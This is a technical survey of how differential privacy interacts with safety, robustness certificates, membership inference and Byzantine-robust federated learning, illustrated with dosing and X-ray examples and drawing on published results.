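The newest work on private reinforcement learning still concentrates on reward. For example, *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) proves joint DP and a regret bound for problems where the rewards can change unpredictably.

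Research on federated learning, in which separate devices or hospitals train a shared policy, comes closer to combining privacy and safety but doesn't offer formal privacy. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity* (Jin, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) presents a method in which each participant observes only one of the safety constraints. Participants exchange policies instead of patient data, and the shared policy provably converges to one that meets every constraint. The proof doesn't limit harm during training, and the method adds no noise to the policies. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) trains for the participant whose constraint is hardest to meet, and tests this related approach on ten simulated pole-balancing tasks, each with its own safety budget. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and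 Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) leaves explicit privacy guarantees for its federated methods to future work.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) warns that differential privacy could make safety constraints uncertain and suggests training that accounts for this uncertainty.

A combined method looks possible in principle. A learner could compute cautious harm estimates from private counters and use the baseline policy until it can prove another policy safe. Joint DP would hold because everything after the counters is post-processing. The safety proof would hold if the margins covered both sampling error and the noise in the counters. The learner would have to get the baseline's expected harm from public data or use some of the privacy budget to estimate it. It is less clear whether such a learner could improve on the baseline with a realistic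 number of patients.

### Learning from old records

Offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner studies existing records and releases one policy at the end, adds much less noise because it needs only one noisy version of each count instead of a new one after every patient. It also avoids experiments on patients.

Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Differential Privacy*, add Gaussian noise to each count and then adjust the results so that the transitions out of a state add up to the visits to that state. Their margin for the noise is 4√(H ln(4HS²A/β)/ρ), where β is the accepted probability of error and ρ is the parameter of zero-concentrated DP. For the dosing app, with β = 0.05 and a level of privacy equivalent to ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the margin is about 330 records, compared with the 277,000 that PUCB's formula gave.

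With a margin of 330, a dose with 10,000 records and 100 cases of harm has a certified harm rate of about 4.4%, before sampling error, which could be useful to a doctor. For a dose with 1,000 records and ten cases, the certified rate is still 51%.

Qiao and Wang's offline method is cautious about reward but not about harm. When a noisy count is below the margin, real visits can't be distinguished from noise, so the method treats every next state as equally likely. A safety proof would have to assume the most harmful next state instead. The method also needs records that cover the treatments a good policy would use. If doctors have never given a certain dose in a certain state, even exact counts give no information about its risks there.

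### What a trained policy reveals

Exchanging policies instead of data protects privacy only if the policies reveal little. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated robots that had learned to navigate 20 floor plans of 7 × 7 squares. The attacker could ask how the robot would act in any situation, and knew the position of the goal, the rewards and some general rules about floor plans. The attack generated many possible floor plans, worked out the best policy for each, and kept the plans whose policies most resembled the robot's. It then combined and randomly altered these plans and repeated the process.

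When the robot revealed the probability of each action, the attack identified 95.83% of the squares correctly, or about 47 of 49. When the robot revealed only its chosen action, the figure was 89.55%. Random search identified 69% and 61%, so much of the plan was easy to guess.

Pan and colleagues suggest that robots that can navigate unfamiliar buildings would be harder to attack, because they would not have memorized one floor plan. They didn't test this, but if they are right, the same property would help both safety and privacy. One of their robots kept following its old route around obstacles after the researchers had removed them, which is also poor behaviour in a changing environment.

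Differential privacy might not stop this attack. If many users' data come from the same building, the floor plan doesn't depend on any one user's data. Differential privacy would protect it only if each user had a separate building and the guarantee covered everything that user contributed.

In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Husain and colleagues (2022) tried to reconstruct the rewards from policies trained with differential privacy. They trained the policies with eight private algorithms on 24 grid maps, with ε between 0.1 and 10. The reconstruction error did not depend on ε, and they concluded that private policies fail to protect the reward function.

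The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The error was also about the same with no privacy, which could mean that the attack was too inaccurate to benefit from extra information. Many different reward functions can lead to the same policy, and the attack picks the one with the smallest total size. The study's privacy definition also covers only small changes to the rewards, with a straight-line distance of at most 1, so it doesn't guarantee that the whole reward function stays hidden.

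Neither attack identified a person in the training data. Membership inference attacks try to work out whether a particular person's record was in that data. According to *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (Rio, Barlier and Colin, 2025), Gomrokchi and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning in 2023. Without seeing inside the policy, they inferred whether a user's full sequence of states and actions had been used to train it. Pan and colleagues had thought that membership inference did not apply to reinforcement learning. Differential privacy is designed to limit membership inference.

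### Private training of neural network policies

Counters don't work for policies that take in many continuous measurements, such as blood glucose and insulin levels. For these, engineers usually train a neural network by policy gradients, which repeatedly adjust its parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rio, Barlier and colleagues, 2024) presents a private method that learns a model of the environment from old records. The same group's 2025 method trains the policy directly on new users. The algorithm computes one proposed change to the parameters from each user's data and shortens any change that exceeds a set length. It then averages the changes from a group of users, adds Gaussian noise and updates the policy. It uses each user's data only once, so privacy losses don't add up over updates.

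On a simple pole-balancing task, privacy protection hardly reduced performance until ε approached 1. Simulated insulin dosing for patients with type 1 diabetes was harder. The table shows the average total reward in two versions of the task, with the uncertainty across training runs.

| Task | No privacy | ε ≈ 38 | ε ≈ 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing, version 0 | 79 ± 48 | 110 ± 5 | 17 ± 58 |
| Dosing, version 1 | 100 ± 52 | 21 ± 53 | −25 ± 59 |

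Rio and colleagues describe the effect on performance as limited. That is hard to reconcile with the second version, where the average falls from 100 to below zero at ε ≈ 8. The guarantee is also weak, since ε = 8 allows a probability ratio of about 3,000 and ε = 38 allows about 3 × 10¹⁶. The guarantee also covers only one day of a patient's data.

Limiting the length of each change may help safety a little, because it keeps any one update from moving the parameters too far. Rio and colleagues derive how short the changes must be for a noisy update to have a high probability of moving the parameters no more than a chosen distance. But a small change in a network's parameters can still cause a large change in its behaviour, and the proof doesn't limit the resulting harm. The insulin experiments had no separate safety limit, and their average rewards don't show how often a simulated patient's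 blood glucose became dangerously low.

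## Robustness certificates and the privacy of training data

A small change to a neural network's input can cause a large change in its output. An adversarial example is an image altered on purpose to cause an error in this way. If a hospital uses a network to read chest X-rays, a robustness certificate proves that no change smaller than a given size would alter the network's diagnosis. Training the network with methods that protect patients' privacy may weaken these certificates, and training it to strengthen them may expose information about the patients whose X-rays it was trained on.

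### How noisy votes certify a prediction

The most common method is randomized smoothing. The hospital makes many copies of an X-ray, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and has the network classify them all. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. If a noisy copy gets the top answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change with a straight-line (ℓ2) length below

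r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, for example 0.9 into 1.28.

To see why, suppose an attacker changes the image by a distance r, which moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the top answer from the rest, and the cloud moves straight towards it. The top answer's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The formula gives the distance at which these two shares are equal.

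With pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. In an image of 28 × 28 pixels, this radius covers a change of up to 64% of the range in a single pixel, or up to 2.3% of the range in every pixel at once.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, describes the usual remedy, which is to replace p_A with a lower confidence bound and p_B with an upper one. These bounds limit the radius, so even if the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies of an input, p_A could be as low as 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is at most 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the radius can reach 1.9.

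More noise allows a larger radius, but too much destroys the information that distinguishes the classes, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Ordinary networks are also not robust to Gaussian noise, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), so smoothing works badly with them. Engineers usually solve this by training the network on noisy images.

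### Noise on inputs and noise on gradients

The first certificates of this kind came from differential privacy. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network, so that the scores for each class satisfy (ε, δ)-DP with respect to small changes in the image. The average score of any class can then change only from s to at most e^ε s + δ. A prediction is therefore robust if

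top score > e^(2ε) · runner-up's score + (1 + e^ε)δ.

With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and a runner-up at 0.2, the top score has to exceed 0.68. At σ = 0.5, this proof covers changes of up to about 0.1, while the later smoothing formula gives 0.33 for the same two values. The PixelDP condition already accounts for the largest effect δ could have, so δ does not make the certificate less certain. The only uncertainty comes from estimating the average scores. Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed 300 noisy predictions per image, which took 42 times as long as a single prediction.

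PixelDP uses the mathematics of privacy, but its inventors state that it does not protect patients in the training data. To protect them, engineers use differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which works much like the private policy training for insulin dosing. For each record in a random batch, DP-SGD computes the gradient, which gives the change to the network's parameters that would most quickly reduce the error on that record. It shortens any gradient longer than a set length C to that length, sums the gradients, and adds noise proportional to C.

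| | PixelDP | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Where the noise goes | Input or an early layer | Gradients during training |
| Neighbouring data | Two images a small distance apart | Two training sets that differ in one record |
| What the proof covers | One prediction | Every training record |

A hospital can use both kinds of noise, training a network with DP-SGD for privacy and then smoothing its predictions for robustness. The smoothing is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee for patients in the training data.

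### Why private training alone gives weak certificates

Shortened and noisy gradients slow down learning, and a limited privacy budget may force engineers to stop early. In a half-trained network, a small change to a new image can often change the output a lot. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analysed a simple network mathematically and found a second cause of this sensitivity. The noise adds random patterns, unrelated to the task, to the network's weights. The weights also grow as training continues, and larger weights amplify an attacker's change. The paper's upper bound on the loss under attack therefore increases with the privacy noise, though the actual loss need not increase as much.

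In experiments at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a private network classified 58% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but its accuracy fell to 3% under attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%. These figures do not show how much of each drop was due to privacy, because the table has no non-private network for comparison and ordinary networks also fail almost completely on CIFAR-10 under attack.

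*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites a stronger result by Boenisch and colleagues, in which private training raised the success rate of attacks from 19% to 95%. The paper calls these membership inference attacks, but the passage is about adversarial examples, and DP-SGD should make membership inference harder.

*Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of privacy from the effect of training on clean images. Its method, DP-CERT, makes several noisy copies of each training image, averages the gradients of the copies and the original, and then limits the length of the average to C. Because the limit applies after averaging, a patient's X-ray can change the total by at most C, and the extra copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. If the limit applied separately to each of five versions of the X-ray, they could change the total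 by up to 5C, and the same guarantee would require five times the noise.

DP-CERT was tested on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. All private networks had ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a smoothed network classifies correctly and certifies. The table shows it for a radius of 0.25 and σ = 0.25. The last column gives ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 without smoothing.

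| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not private, clean images | 83.6% | 55.5% | 9.5% | 94.8% |
| DP-SGD, clean images | 88.3% | 53.2% | 3.3% | 89.7% |
| DP-CERT, random noise | 95.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% | 87.6% |
| DP-CERT, adversarial noise | 96.0% | 75.9% | 44.3% | 87.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the non-private network does no better than guessing the same class every time. DP-SGD does worse than the non-private network on CIFAR-10, slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST and better on MNIST. Privacy is therefore not the main reason for the weak certificates. Networks trained only on clean images classify noisy images poorly, with or without privacy. Adding noisy copies to the training data fixes most of this, but lowers ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points. The comparison has no non-private network trained on noisy copies, so it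 doesn't show how much privacy lowers certified accuracy when training includes such copies.

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 from 44% to 25%, but slightly increased the average certified radius, from 0.275 to 0.299.

The improvement over earlier private methods is harder to judge. According to the paper's abstract, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is up to 2.5 times that of TransDenoiser, the leading earlier private method. In the text, it is "over 250% better" at a radius of 0.7, which would be at least 3.5 times. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues took TransDenoiser's results from its own paper and used a different pretrained network, so some of the gain may come from the network. Their method is certainly simpler, and the version that needs the least computation, which uses plain random noise, did about as well as the more elaborate ones.

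The best predictor of which images get large certified radii was the local Lipschitz constant, the most that the network's internal representation of an image can change per unit of change in the image. Images with larger radii had lower constants, and DP-CERT left fewer images with very high constants than DP-SGD did. A hospital could use this measure to find X-rays that its network is likely to misread after a small change. Lowering the constant may not be enough to improve the certificates, though. On MNIST, one version of DP-CERT had much lower constants than the others but almost the same certified accuracy.

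### Certificates against altered training records

Private training also limits backdoor attacks, in which someone alters a few training records so that a small mark on a later image triggers an error. This works because group privacy limits how much a few records can change the trained network.

Suppose a hospital trains many networks with pure DP at ε = 0.1, and for one X-ray, 90% of them predict "normal" and 10% "pneumonia". Altering k training records can multiply the minority's share by at most e^(0.1k), so altering up to 16 records cannot change the majority prediction. At ε = 3, altering one record could multiply the minority's share by 20, so the majority would have to start above 97.5% to be safe. The privacy level in the DP-CERT tests therefore gives little protection against altered training records.

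*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends this reasoning to an attacker who alters both the training records and the test image. It combines DP-SGD with noise on the test image in a single certificate. A single pair of ε and δ describes such a combination poorly, so the method uses the whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. It calculates a profile for the training and another for the test-time noise, and combines them numerically. If p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two answers and δ(ε) is the combined profile, the prediction is safe when

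max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

The method produced joint certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper also corrects an earlier analysis of DP-SGD that did not account for how sensitivity grows with the number of altered records. The main drawback is computing time, because the hospital has to train many networks to estimate the vote shares.

### How robust training exposes training records

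Ordinary training aims to make a network classify each training image correctly, while robust training aims to make it also classify every image within a set distance of each training image correctly. This gives each training image more influence on the network. The network may also become more robust around its training images than around new ones, and an attacker can measure this difference.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six methods of robust training. Their attack guesses that an image was in the training data if the network's confidence in the correct answer exceeds a threshold. Half of the images they tested it on were training images, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They defined the attacker's advantage as twice the amount by which the attack's accuracy exceeds 50%. The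 table shows the results of their strongest attack on several networks. "Robust accuracy" is the network's accuracy under a simulated adversarial attack or, for interval bounds, the accuracy that a proof guarantees under any adversarial attack of the given size.

| Dataset | Training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, new images | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | Ordinary | 4.5% | 2.9% | 55.9% |
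| Yale Face | Interval bounds | 89.6% | 36.8% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial examples | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 4.4% | 4.1% | 57.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial examples | 96.9% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Interval bounds | 79.2% | 74.2% | 52.7% |

Interval bounds, which track the range of values each part of the network could take, caused the largest leak. On Yale Face, a set of 2,414 photographs of 38 people, the attacker's advantage was 52%, or 4.5 times the 12% for the ordinary network. Most of the increase came from the certificate. The attack on the network with interval bounds was right 60% of the time using the network's ordinary confidence, 66% using its confidence under simulated attack, and 76% using its guaranteed worst-case confidence. A hospital that publishes a certificate with every diagnosis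 could therefore reveal more about its training patients than one that publishes only the diagnosis.

On Fashion-MNIST, interval bounds and the two other provable methods leaked less than ordinary training. Song and colleagues attribute this to poor fit. The network trained with interval bounds classified only 90% of its own training images correctly, compared with 100% for the ordinary one, so it had little chance to memorize them. When they used one of the provable methods to train a network on a smaller set of CIFAR-10 images that it could fit, leakage rose above that of ordinary training.

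PixelDP also leaked. The attack was right 64% of the time on a PixelDP network for CIFAR-10, compared with 57% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. (The paper's appendix gives the ordinary figure as 56%, which matches its result for Yale Face.)

These percentages overstate what an attacker could do in practice, because members of a training set are usually rare. Suppose an attack correctly flags 76% of members and wrongly flags 24% of non-members. If one person in a hundred is a member, only about 3% of the people it flags will be members.

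DP-SGD can limit the leak. Under pure DP, the accuracy of any attack on a balanced set of people cannot exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Guaranteeing an accuracy below the 76% measured on Yale Face requires ε below about 1.15. At ε = 3 the bound is 95%, although real attacks may be much less accurate.

### Whether overfitting is to blame

The gap between robustness on training images and on new ones explains most of these results. Song and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial versions of none, half, three quarters or all of the training images. This gap grew from 0 to 33, 43 and 49 points, and the attack's accuracy rose from 57% to 67%, 72% and 76%. The gap in ordinary accuracy stayed at 12 or 13 points in the last three cases, so it can't explain why the attack's accuracy rose from 67% to 76% across them.

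Reducing the robustness gap also reduced the leak. An added training penalty pushed the network to treat original and altered images alike. On Yale Face, it cut the gap from 21 to 11 points and the privacy attack's accuracy from 69% to 63%. The network's accuracy under attack on new faces rose from 78% to 89%, while its ordinary accuracy fell by two points. In this case, better generalization improved both privacy and safety.

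Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, concluded that robustness need not reduce privacy. He measured overfitting by the average difference in loss between new and training examples, and proved when robust training increases it for a simple linear classifier. In his model, each feature has an average of μ in one class and −μ in the other, with standard deviation s. For perturbations smaller than μ, the robust classifier overfits more than the ordinary one once the number of training examples n exceeds a threshold near s²/μ². If s is ten times μ, the threshold is about 100 examples. With fewer, the robust classifier overfits less. Overfitting disappears in both classifiers as n grows, but the robust one needs much more data.

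Hayes also proved that with perturbations of 2μ, robust training overfits less at every n. This result is of limited use because a change of 2μ can turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. If the attacker can change each feature by that much, the best robust classifier with plenty of data has weights of zero, and it is private because it has learned nothing. Hayes reports that classification error still fell to zero in simulations, but accepts that such perturbations change an example's true class.

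In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a realistic perturbation, robust networks resisted membership inference better than ordinary ones when the training set had between 200 and 500 images. With larger training sets, they were more vulnerable than ordinary networks. Most useful image classifiers are trained on more than 500 images, so the evidence still suggests that robustness conflicts with privacy for them. However, the conflict comes from how well current methods generalize, and no one has proved that it is unavoidable.

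Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, found a different conflict, between privacy and robustness, which better generalization may not remove. They studied attacks that use a face-recognition network to reconstruct what a person looks like. Several defences against these attacks worked only to the extent that they made the network less robust. A straight line relating the two effects explained 95% of the variation between defences. Each percentage-point drop in reconstruction came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the adversarial change. When they trained a network to rely on patterns that people can't see and that small changes destroy, successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%.

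Torp and colleagues argue that a robust network has to rely on visible, stable features, such as the shape of a face, which an attacker can turn back into a picture. Memorization seems to matter much less. When they gave the training photographs random labels, the network memorized them with 99.6% accuracy, but reconstruction failed.

Memorization still matters for membership inference. The network with random labels correctly classified 99.6% of its training photographs but only 0.1% of new ones. An attacker who knew the labels could tell almost perfectly which photographs were in the training set by checking whether the network classified them correctly. The two attacks measure different kinds of privacy, and a defence against one may do nothing against the other. Record-level DP, for example, limits membership inference but may not hide a face that appears in many training photographs.

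### From fairness constraints to safety constraints

Other constraints on training can have the same effect as robustness. Chang and Shokri studied networks trained to have similar error rates for different groups of people. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), which summarizes their results, reports that equalizing the error rates made membership inference easier against the group that the original model had treated worse. The risk to this group was greater when the constraint was stricter and when the original model was more biased.

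Memorization again explains this. If a group is small, the network may have too few examples to learn a general pattern for it. It can still reduce its errors on that group's training records by memorizing them, which satisfies the constraint but exposes the people in the records.

The same overview cites a proof that in some cases no differentially private training can satisfy a fairness constraint exactly. This follows from the earlier argument about hard limits, since under pure DP, training could choose only models that satisfy the constraint for every possible dataset. A model that gives everyone the same answer is useless, even though it has equal rates of positive answers for all groups.

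Part of this also applies to safety constraints. Suppose a hospital trains a dosing model that must not give an overdose to any patient in the hospital's records. Training will put extra weight on patients whose safe dose is unusually low. If only three of these patients carry a rare genetic variant, the model may fit each of them individually. Anyone who sees that the model chooses doses unusually well for one carrier could then guess that this person was in the training data.

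It is still a conjecture that safety constraints leak this much in practice. The experiments here tested robustness and fairness, and none attacked a model trained to keep doses or expected harm within a limit. The robustness results suggest that the hospital could check by comparing how often the model breaks the limit for training patients and for new ones, then running membership inference on the patients with the lowest safe doses. A large difference would also be a safety problem, because the model would stay within the limit mainly for people whose safe dose the hospital already knew.

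DP-SGD would reduce the exposure of the three carriers by preventing the model from fitting their data closely. But in Xu and Chen's analysis, the bound on the error that privacy noise causes grows as a group's share of the data shrinks. The model would then be more likely to give the next carrier a dangerous dose.

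## Federated learning when the server may not look at updates

Hospitals that may not pool their patients' records can still train a model together. In federated learning, the records stay where they are, and a central server combines what the participants learn from them. The participants, or clients, can be hospitals, companies or individual phones. One round of training usually goes as follows:

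1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own records and works out an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters.
3. The clients send their updates to the server.
4. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model.

The server never receives a record, but it may be able to reconstruct some of the training data from a client's update (Hou, Li and colleagues, *PriRoAgg*, 2024). Clients therefore often hide their updates by adding noise, as in local DP, or by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for every parameter. One client adds these numbers to its update and the other subtracts them, so each update looks random to the server, but the random numbers cancel in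 the sum.

Hiding individual updates from the server also makes faulty ones hard to detect. Suppose that for one parameter, 99 hospitals send changes close to 0.1, and the hundredth sends −50 because of a software fault. The average is then about −0.4, so one hospital has reversed the direction of the change. A server that sees every value can remove the faulty one or use the median, which is still about 0.1. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, about −40. If each hospital instead adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 to its change before sending it, about one in 80 hospitals without a fault will send a value at least as far from 0.1 as −50 is, so the server can't tell which hospital has the fault.

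### The cost of having both privacy and robustness

An adversarial client can send any update, and a training method is robust if it still produces a good model when some clients are adversarial. In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) worked out how much accuracy a method must lose to be both private and robust. They considered n clients with m records each and a model with d parameters. Up to f clients are adversarial, where f is less than n/2, and nobody knows which. The server follows the protocol but may try to learn about the records, so everything a client sends must satisfy record-level DP.

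They measured error by how far the model's average loss on the honest clients' records exceeds the lowest possible loss. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that every such method can have an error of at least

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²,

where G measures how much the honest clients' data differ.

The term d/(ε²nm²) is the error due to privacy alone. We can derive it by considering the method run on n copies of one hospital's database. Each record then passes through n private clients, which raises the total privacy parameter to about ε√n. Any private estimate of d averages from m records has squared error of at least order d/m² divided by the square of the privacy parameter, which here gives d/(ε²nm²).

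The term (f/n)G² is the error due to robustness alone. If honest hospitals treat different kinds of patients, the server can't distinguish an honest hospital with unusual patients from an adversarial one. Neither more records per hospital nor longer training removes this error.

The remaining term, (f/n)/(ε²m²), is the extra error from requiring both privacy and robustness to adversarial clients. The proof uses one client with real data, f clients whose records all equal −1, and n − f − 1 clients whose records all equal +1. Any group of n − f clients could be the honest ones, so the server's answer has to be close to the average of every such group. Allouah and colleagues show that such an answer can be used to estimate the real client's average, with an error at most about (n − f)/(f + 1) times the method's own error. But that client's messages are private, so nobody can estimate its average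 with a squared error below order 1/(ε²m²). The method's own error must therefore be at least about f/n times that bound. In practice, adversarial clients can disguise harmful updates as privacy noise.

Suppose 100 hospitals have 10,000 records each, 10 of the hospitals are adversarial, the model has a million parameters and ε = 1. The privacy term is then 10⁻⁴ and the extra term is 10⁻⁹. The extra term is f/d times the privacy term, or one in 100,000, so it is negligible in this formula. Differences between the hospitals matter much more. With G = 0.1, the robustness term is 10⁻³, ten times the privacy term. The extra term is large relative to the privacy term only in small models. In a dosing model with 20 parameters, it would be half the privacy term, though both would be tiny.

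Protecting privacy reduces accuracy much more when each client has little data. A million phones with one record each would hold as many records in total as in the hospital example, but the privacy term would be 1 instead of 10⁻⁴. A hospital needs less noise because it adds the noise to an average over many records, while each phone has to hide a single record.

The proof of the privacy term formally requires ε to be very small, below about 0.006 in the hospital example. Allouah and colleagues say that another proof technique would remove this condition but weaken the bound by a logarithmic factor. The proof of the extra term requires only that ε be below 1.

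### An algorithm that reaches the bound

Allouah and colleagues also designed an algorithm, SAFE-DSHB, whose error matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. In each round:

1. Each client computes a noisy average gradient g from a random batch of its records, as in DP-SGD.
2. It mixes g with its previous message, and sends βm + (1 − β)g, where m is the previous message and β is between 0 and 1.
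3. The server combines the messages with a robust rule and updates the model.

The mixing in the second step is called momentum. It is needed because every extra round weakens privacy, so training for T rounds requires noise with a variance proportional to T. Momentum averages the noise over many rounds, and in the proof this reduces the noise's effect on the final model by a factor of T. This cancels the increase in variance, so longer training doesn't increase the error from the privacy noise. Momentum uses only gradients that are already noisy, so it is post-processing and doesn't weaken privacy further.

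The server's robust rule is called SMEA, for smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging. It considers every possible group of n − f clients. For each group, it finds the direction in which the messages vary most and measures their variance in that direction. It then averages the messages of the group with the smallest such variance. The squared distance between this average and the honest clients' average is at most κ times the honest messages' variance in their own worst direction, where

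κ = (4f/(n − f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))².

With 10 adversarial clients among 100, κ is 0.56.

The extra error is small only because SMEA's guarantee depends on the variance in the worst direction. Simpler robust rules, such as the median of each parameter separately, have guarantees that depend on the total variance over all parameters. Privacy noise affects every parameter, so this total grows with d. The extra term in the error bound then becomes (f/n) · d/(ε²m²), which is f times the privacy term instead of f/d times, so with 10 adversarial clients it would be ten times the privacy term.

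This result corrects a 2021 conjecture by Guerraoui and colleagues that combining privacy and robustness was impractical because the number of records in each batch would have to grow with the number of parameters. According to the 2023 paper, which Guerraoui co-wrote, that analysis relied on an unnecessarily strict condition for robustness. Larger models do need more data, but this is already true for privacy alone. A model with 100 times as many parameters needs ten times as many records per hospital to keep the privacy term the same.

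The ratio f/d can still understate the harm from adversarial clients, because it leaves out constants. In the paper's convergence theorem, part of the error comes from privacy noise and grows with d, and adversarial clients also multiply that part by 1 + 144κ, which is 82 in the hospital example. The true factor is probably much smaller, but the theorem establishes how the error grows with the size of the model, and a hospital could not use it to predict how much ten adversarial clients would harm its own model. The matching bound also applies only to loss functions shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. For neural networks, the paper proves a weaker result, a bound on how steep the loss still is where training ends.

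SMEA is also far too slow for this example, because it would have to check about 17 trillion ways to choose 90 clients from 100. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) replaces it with a faster filter called CAF. CAF starts by giving all clients equal weight, finds the direction in which their messages vary most, and lowers the weights of the clients that contribute most to that variance. It repeats this at most about 2f times and returns the weighted average from the round in which the maximum variance was smallest. CAF's κ is only 1.5 times that of SMEA.

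### Noise that cancels between clients

The 2025 algorithm, CafCor, also needs less noise. Each pair of clients shares a secret seed for generating random numbers and uses it to add noise that cancels in the sum, like the masks in secure aggregation. Each client also adds a small amount of independent noise that doesn't cancel. The server sees every noisy message and can filter out suspicious ones.

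Adversarial clients make this less efficient. If the server excludes one, the noise that honest clients shared with it no longer cancels. If an adversarial client gives its seeds to the server, the server can subtract that noise from the honest clients' messages, leaving only their other noise to protect them. For user-level DP, Allouah and colleagues proved an error bound for CafCor of order (f + 1)d/(n²ε²), ignoring logarithms and differences between clients. The error is of order d/(n²ε²) under central DP and d/(nε²) under local DP. With 100 clients, five of them adversarial, these formulas put CafCor's error at about six times that of central DP and local DP's at 100 times. If CafCor used a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter, its bound would be 500 times that of central DP.

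In a test on handwritten digits with 100 clients, CafCor classified 83% of the digits correctly with five adversarial clients, the same as central DP with none. Training with local DP reached about 30% at most. When the adversarial clients shared their seeds with the server, CafCor's accuracy fell by eight percentage points.

But ε was 26 to 28 in these tests, which allows a probability ratio of more than 10¹¹. In a similar test on images of clothing, ε was about 40. All the honest clients also had the same kind of data, so G was small. The experiments show that the filter still works with this amount of noise, but they don't show whether the method can be accurate with enough privacy to protect anyone.

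The choice of filter also mattered in practice. In a test at a record-level ε of 13.7, five of the 15 clients were adversarial and trained on wrong labels. CAF reached about 90% accuracy, nearly the same as training without adversarial clients. The trimmed mean and two kinds of median reached little more than 50% at best.

### Why a trusted server removes the conflict

A trusted server can see the exact updates, remove the outliers and then add noise once to the result. Allouah and colleagues cite research from 2022 showing that privacy and robustness reinforce each other in this setting. Both require that no small group of clients has much influence on the outcome.

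The median shows how robustness helps privacy. Suppose a server chooses the median at random from a list of candidates, much as the cutoff is chosen for private prediction sets. Each candidate's weight is multiplied by e^(−ε/2) for every client whose value would have to change to make that candidate the median. Changing one client's value changes the number of required changes by at most one, so the choice satisfies pure DP with parameter ε. If 900 of 1,000 clients report values between 0.09 and 0.11, moving the median out of that range requires changing at least 400 clients' values. At ε = 1, any candidate outside the range has a relative weight of at most e^(−200). The server can therefore protect every client and still give an accurate answer. An average lacks this robustness because a single extreme value can move it a long way.

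User-level DP makes training more robust to poisoning because group privacy then applies to whole clients. Under pure DP, an attacker who controls the data or updates of k users can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this reasoning to policies learned from previously collected data, using post-processing to carry the guarantee from the training data to the policy's behavior.

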